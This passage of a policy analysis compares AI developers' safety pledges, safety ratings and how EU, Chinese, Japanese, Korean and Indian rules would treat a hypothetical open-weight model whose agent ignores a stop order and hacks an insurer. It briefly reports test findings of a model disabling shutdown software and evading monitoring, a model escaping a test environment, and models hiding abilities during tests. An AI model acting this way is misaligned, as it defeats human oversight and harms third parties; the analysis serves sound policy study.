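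The Chinese companies agreed to set "realistic safety risk baselines", which could work like Seoul's thresholds, but they did not commit to stopping or to any other specific response if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

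The commitments may still carry more weight in China than voluntary commitments would elsewhere. The industry ministry oversees CAICT, the think tank that announced them, and guides the alliance. According to Singer, the alliance's earlier pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that sign may therefore expect their promises to become law.

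In July 2025, CAICT and other institutes presented a revised version, the China AI Safety and Development Association's (CnAISDA) *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The revision added commitments to cooperate internationally and to assess how people could misuse AI in high-risk settings.

The revision is weaker on loss of control, though. In 2024 the companies promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The 2025 text drops those words and discusses misuse instead, so companies can still do this research but no longer promise to.

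AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. That is weak evidence that it refused to sign, because the published framework does not list company signatories. DeepSeek had also reportedly just described how it was carrying out the first set of commitments.

### Why companies are missing

Meta's rejection of the EU Code is the clearest case of a company choosing not to sign. Meta announced its decision before the Commission published the first signatures, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

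Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments also approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed that day. He doesn't say which others they approached, so it is unclear whether Alibaba or Tencent declined an invitation or never received one. He adds that the companies that stayed out did not necessarily lack interest.

The best explanation for the absence of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek is probably that they signed a domestic equivalent instead. Singer notes that an idea gains legitimacy in Chinese policy from having Chinese roots. But companies could sign both, as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did.

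Politics may explain why no Chinese company signed the Paris Call, which the Chinese government also avoided. This is only an inference, and the Seoul summit provides some evidence against it, because Zhipu signed there even though the Chinese government endorsed none of the official texts.

Chinese developers' reasons for staying out of the EU Code are unknown, but politics is a less convincing explanation here. Providers can sign the Code at any time, and a Chinese company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same legal duties as Mistral. Signing would also reduce its paperwork.

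Other companies have less reason to sign because they have no frontier model. Reliance, TCS and SoftBank mostly fund, sell or install models that other companies build. LG, SK Telecom and NTT train their own, but these are well behind the leading models. However, Samsung and Naver had no frontier model either when they signed at Seoul.

At the Seoul summit, LG AI Research and SK Telecom were among fourteen companies that joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a broader text about responsible AI, innovation and shared benefits. In Japan, SoftBank and NTT promised to report under the Hiroshima code. These texts are partial substitutes, but a company can honour them without ever deciding when a model is too dangerous to build.

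Some companies may be missing from the Paris Call because France did not invite them to the meeting, which had about 50 participants and no public guest list. But the declaration stayed open to new endorsements, so companies could sign without attending. Google's reason for not signing is not public, and its absence is especially puzzling because it had already signed the EU Code, which requires much more.

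The cause of Moonshot's absence is also unknown. It has had a capable model since at least January 2025, when Singer listed it among the Chinese companies whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1. Yet it is not on the Seoul, EU or Paris lists, or among the first seventeen signatories of the Chinese commitments. It may have joined the Chinese commitments later without publicity, but there is no sign that it did.

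### People who signed for themselves

The Chinese signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academics. One of them, Ya-Qin Zhang, was president of Baidu until 2019, but he signed as a professor at Tsinghua University, so his signature is not evidence of Baidu's policy.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, one of two further statements that autumn. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system should cross. Their examples included systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that people cannot shut down. With less than a month left before that deadline, none of the intergovernmental texts contains such a limit.

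In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. Chinese scientists including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the statement.

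The Future of Life Institute also checked whether anyone at eight leading AI companies had signed, and reported the results in *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Nobody had signed at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI. The only chief executive among the signatories was Zhang Peng of Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu.

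Zhang has far more influence over his company than an engineer does. But he endorsed a ban for everyone, which is different from promising that Z.ai would stop alone. A chief executive can sincerely want such a ban and keep competing until it takes effect. Promises with a deadline are better evidence about conduct.

### Whether the Seoul signatories kept their promises

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, which was the promise outsiders could check most easily. Twenty companies eventually signed, but a later study found only twelve frameworks to score. Their scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The frameworks most often lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and a clear point at which the company would pause.

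In autumn 2025, AI Frontiers called compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs. As of mid-2026, Zhipu and Mistral had not published full safety frameworks. Mistral may have one that it has not published, because the EU Code requires at most a public summary.

Even the companies that published safety frameworks are imperfect evidence that signing changes behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published versions of theirs before the Seoul summit, so they promised something they were already doing. Naver is better evidence because it published its framework within about a month of signing.

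Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed at Seoul, but all four have since weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, although the Seoul promise not to develop an uncontrollable model had no exception for competition.

A company can weaken its safety framework without violating the wording of the Seoul commitments, but this makes its signature much less useful to a government that relied on it.

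### The safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent comparison that includes Chinese companies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for existential safety. They used public documents up to 3 June and companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

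| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | No | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | 0.33 | F |

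The seven companies that signed at Seoul average 1.45, while the two that did not, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67. The gap comes entirely from the American signatories. The other two signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, average 0.61, slightly less than Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Signing the EU Code doesn't predict the scores well either. Meta refused to sign and came fourth, ahead of xAI and Mistral. With so few companies, these averages can't establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that a signature alone marks a safer developer.

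Signing also slightly raises a company's score on the index. Five of the 37 indicators give credit for joining voluntary schemes, endorsing the superintelligence statement or answering the institute's own survey. Z.ai did better than Alibaba on these indicators because it signed at Seoul, its chief executive backed the statement and it returned the survey, yet the two companies' overall scores differed by only 0.01.

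There are other reasons to treat the scores with caution. The panel includes people who have publicly warned about extinction, such as Stuart Russell, Zeng Yi, an early Chinese signatory of the 2023 statement, and David Krueger, who initiated it. They may be stricter about existential safety than other experts. A company that keeps good practices private will also score badly, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey.

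The grades for separate areas are more informative than the totals. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- for current harms but Fs for risk assessment and existential safety. Chinese regulation would produce roughly this pattern, since its mandatory tests concentrate on content. The reviewers similarly thought the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected the country's rules rather than the companies' own safety work, and they called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

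They still found differences among the three companies. Alibaba performed better than expected on safety benchmarks and disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to be misaligned. Z.ai was generally more open and had some means of responding to incidents. DeepSeek had no progress to report and fell from a D to an F in about half a year.

Mistral's result is the most awkward for European governments because it came last despite having signed at Seoul and joined the EU Code. The reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently downplayed frontier risks and sometimes dismissed them. Four months later, Mistral signed the Paris Call, which names loss of control as a risk. The next edition should show whether signing led Mistral to act, for example by publishing a plan for keeping its models under control.

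The index's ratings have been poor for some time. Cumming reported in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) that companies' practices were already far behind their public promises in the previous edition. The index omits Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot and every company in South Korea, Japan and India.

### What Chinese developers publish about their models

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, covered more Chinese companies by asking only whether they had published safety results for their models. It checked 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the researchers could match a published result to a particular model in 31 cases, and nine of those results were available by the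 time the model came out. They found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

Seven of the nine developers had signed the Chinese industry commitments; the start-ups Moonshot and StepFun had not. Their absence makes little difference to the total, because 31 results among 857 models would be a poor record for almost any group of companies.

The signatories may have kept their word despite these figures. They promised to test models and inform the public about risks, but not to publish the results of each test. A company may have tested a model privately, and some of the 857 models came out before anyone signed. Still, signatories of the Chinese commitments asked for oversight by "all stakeholders", and outsiders can't oversee tests without seeing the results.

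Independent tests can fill some of the gap. In October 2026, a Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions. But the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). It also followed deceptive instructions during long tasks.

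The ability to disable shutdown software is a major part of the argument about loss of control. The test does not show that the model would do this in ordinary use, or that DeepSeek broke its commitments. But under the Seoul text, a company would have to decide in advance how much of this behaviour it could tolerate, and DeepSeek has never promised to do so.

### Moonshot's missing hacking lessons

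Moonshot has signed none of these texts, but it took a safety measure with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which reduced its hacking ability.

For an open-weight model, filtering the training material has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals fairly easily, but adding the missing knowledge takes more work because they have to find suitable material and train the model further.

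Less hacking skill could also make a model slightly worse at escaping from a test, as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 did in August when it bypassed the test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. But filtering doesn't address why a model would try to escape. A government worried about extinction would also want to know how Moonshot tests for such attempts and at what point it would hold a model back.

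Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so it can no longer withdraw the model. It has made no known promise that would require it to remove the cyberattack material from its next model.

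## One model under five sets of rules at the end of 2026

Suppose a company released an open-weight model in October 2026 and ran a public chatbot on it in the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and India, through a local subsidiary in each. The model uses 50 billion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. That is 20% above the EU's threshold and 12% of South Korea's. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has an annual turnover of €2 billion.

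In December, an agent running on the company's servers ignores an instruction to stop. It breaks into a local insurer's network and keeps working from there for three days before engineers shut it down.

| | Before release | Report after the escape | Who may test the model | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, send a model report | To the AI Office within 5 days | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | €60 million (3% of turnover); the Commission can also order a recall |
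| China | Security assessment and filing for the chatbot | To cyberspace officials, usually within 4 hours | Cyberspace officials, before the chatbot's launch | 10 million yuan for the gravest cybersecurity failures; suspension of the service |
| Japan | Nothing binding on safety | None under the AI law, but the company must cooperate if asked | The safety institute, with no power to demand access | None under the AI law |
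| South Korea | Tell users that they are dealing with generative AI | None under the AI law | The safety institute, with no power to demand access | 30 million won, suspended during the grace period |
| India | No safety test; labels on AI-generated content | To the national cybersecurity agency within 6 hours | The safety institute, with no power to demand access | A year in prison or 10 million rupees for ignoring the agency's directions |

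### Before the release

The company's duties in the EU began while the model was still in training. The model crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after about 33 trillion tokens, five-sixths of the way through. But the company had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold, which it presumably knew when it planned the run.

The figure is close enough to the threshold for measurement errors to matter. The Commission accepts compute estimates within a 30% margin, and an honest estimate 30% too low would have been 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold for notification.

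The company would have gained no time by arguing that its model was not among the most capable. According to the European Commission, if officials reject such an argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

In China, the assessment of the chatbot's answers would not have shown that an agent might break into an insurer. Uploading the weights is probably not in itself a service to the public, so a company that did only that could argue that it had nothing to file. Any Chinese firm that built a public chatbot on those weights would have to go through the filing process.

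In Japan, South Korea and India, the company could have released the model without any safety testing. The Hiroshima code recommends testing but is voluntary.

### After the escape

China and India have the shortest reporting deadlines, although neither has a general AI law. Their deadlines come from rules on cybersecurity incidents, which apply whether the intruder is a criminal, a faulty program or an AI agent. Other general laws could also apply, such as Japan's privacy law, which would require a first report within about five days if the agent exposed customers' records.

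These reports cover the intrusion and the damage. In several countries the insurer might also have to submit one, perhaps without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. Only the EU would require the company to explain the incident to a regulator that specialises in AI models and already has a file on this model.

Open weights make the escape harder to contain. The Code treats it as a serious security breach when a model copies out its own weights, but this agent could download its weights from a public site.

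In the EU, somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which here is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who did it would have none of a provider's duties. The original company would have no control over the altered copy.

### Testing and fines

Once the weights are public, any safety institute with enough hardware can test the model without the developer's permission. This is an advantage of open weights for the institutes in Japan, South Korea and India, which cannot compel a developer to cooperate, but these tests come too late to stop the release.

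The EU can act earlier, since Stan reports that the European Commission can evaluate a model before release. The Commission has also issued procedural rules for evaluations and fines. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, the draft gave inspectors access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. After this escape, access to the hosting infrastructure would matter most, because the company's servers would hold the logs of what the agent did, which the weights alone don't show.

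A €60 million fine would be about 3,000 times South Korea's maximum. If the company appealed, the EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

China's largest possible fine is higher still, but it applies to serious violations of its personal information law, not to losing control of an agent. The fine can reach 5% of turnover, or €100 million for this company. The company could therefore be fined far more if an agent leaked the insurer's customer files than if the agent only refused to shut down.

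### With ten times the compute

At 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would exceed South Korea's compute threshold. The safety duty would apply if the model also met the law's two other conditions, on technology and risk. The fine for disobeying an order to comply would probably be less than the price of one of the chips used to train the model.

The change would add no duties in the EU, although the company would find it harder to argue that its model was unremarkable. The relevant rules in China, Japan and India have no compute threshold, so the company's position there would stay the same.

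### With the weights kept private

If the original model's weights were private, the company's paperwork in the EU would hardly change, since a model with systemic risk gets no open-source exemption. But the EU's duty to secure the weights would do more to prevent theft, because the weights would not already be public. A recall would also work, because the company could switch off access for every customer.

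If the company kept the weights private, the safety institutes in Japan, South Korea and India would need its permission to test the model properly. They could still question the public chatbot, but the company could block their accounts or change the model between tests. Private weights therefore make it harder for outsiders to recognise a dangerous model, though they also make it easier to withdraw one.

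### With the model used only inside the company

The rules are weakest for a model that never reaches a customer, including one that a company uses to build its successor.

In China, the security assessment would no longer apply, since the company would be offering nothing to the public. In South Korea, the original model falls below the threshold anyway. The safety duty might not cover even a much larger model, because the AI Basic Act defines an AI developer as someone who both develops and provides AI. Japan could still ask the company to cooperate if officials knew the model existed.

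In the EU, the company's duties depend on what it does with the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. The exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so if staff in the company's Paris office used the model to handle invoices, the company would probably owe the full set of duties. The Commission's later FAQ describes internal use more briefly and doesn't repeat the point about systemic risk, and neither explanation binds a court.

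The Act excludes research before release, which makes its coverage of other internal uses less clear. Using a model to design its successor, for example, could be covered as the company's internal work or excluded as research. The Commission's cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may clarify how far the exclusion applies to tests, but they might not settle this question. If the company did the work outside Europe and never offered the model there, the EU would have little claim to regulate it at all.

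Governments have reason to doubt that the developer's home regulator will fill the gap. California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, but its frontier AI law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

India's and China's general cybersecurity rules are more useful here than one might expect because they are triggered by what happens to a network, whether or not the company ever sold the model. But officials would learn of the model only after it had caused trouble on a network in their jurisdiction.

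### What each government takes the danger to be

EU officials would want to know whether the company had measured the model's ability to hack and evade control, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. South Korea's safety duty is also based on the danger from the model itself, but it applies only to models above the law's threshold.

Chinese regulators would be more concerned with damage to networks, state security and social order. They require an assessment when a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, so a mediocre chatbot with millions of users matters more under that test than a highly capable model used only inside a laboratory. Officials in Japan and India would look for an existing law or guideline that fits the case, such as the law on computer intrusion.

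The EU's approach is the best suited to extinction risk, because it requires companies to look for dangerous abilities before a model has hurt anyone. A government that relies on existing law usually acts after somebody has suffered a harm the law recognises. China also checks chatbots in advance, but mainly for what they might say.

None of the five governments sticks strictly to one view. The EU also considers how many businesses use a model, which measures its reach rather than its abilities. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists both threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. South Korea regulates "high-impact" AI based on the field where people use it.

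In China, TC260's frameworks describe dangers in the model itself, namely that it could copy itself and seek power. India's guidelines warn that loss of control could disrupt "public order and safety", wording that would also suit a Chinese regulation. Japan relies on guidance but also wants its safety institute to test frontier models as a matter of national security.

These mixtures could make cooperation easier. A Chinese standards official and a European regulator could agree on a test for self-replication even if the official wanted it to protect social stability and the regulator wanted it to enforce a product law. They would find it harder to agree on which models must be tested.

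### What a compute threshold misses

Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations.

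Most of Anthropic's models for the year therefore fall outside South Korea's safety duty, however capable they are. A reply to backslashN's post pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute, so the threshold may still cover a few of the strongest. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ probably covers many more, but Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many.

More efficient training also makes the EU's threshold less effective. If the company in this case reached the same capabilities with 17% less compute, its model would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP and the automatic duties would no longer apply, even though the model would be just as dangerous. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

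Compute caps in an international agreement have the same weakness. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP per model would not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. BackslashN worries that verification plans assume dangerous training needs large sites, which inspectors can watch. But a data centre drawing only 10 megawatts and performing 4 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule could train the model in this case in about 35 days.

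### Triggers based on capability

An alternative is to apply the strict rules once a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a defended network unaided. The history of OpenAI's models supports this approach. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that had practised reasoning through reinforcement learning. After their first stage of training, the two models were about equally good at predicting text, but on a measure of capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. A regulator who looked only at the first stage would have missed most of the difference.

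In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on that first stage. Each laboratory would promise not to go below a certain pretraining loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a better model has a lower loss. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1.

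Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached its limit could put more effort into that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. The company could also look for better training methods while it waited. A threshold on total compute at least counts both pretraining and reinforcement learning, though it ignores how efficiently the compute is used.

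Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid much of this trouble, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but an ability may appear only in the last stage, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. By the time a result is clear, the model may already be capable of escaping.

By contrast, a company knows how much compute a training run will use before the run ends, and usually before it begins. In this case the company could have notified the Commission months before it had a finished model to test, and officials could have used that time to plan an evaluation.

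Compute is therefore better for deciding which companies to watch, and capability is better for deciding what those companies must do. The EU comes close to this approach, since companies can contest the presumption that applies above its compute threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it. South Korea's duty applies only to models that have both high compute and dangerous effects. Applying it to models that meet either condition would cover dangerous models that use less compute, but the ministry would then need people who can judge a model's abilities.

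Neither trigger would catch every dangerous use inside a company. Lorica suggests tracking what share of model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. Companies could report that share every few months without revealing a model's design, but none of the five governments requires them to.
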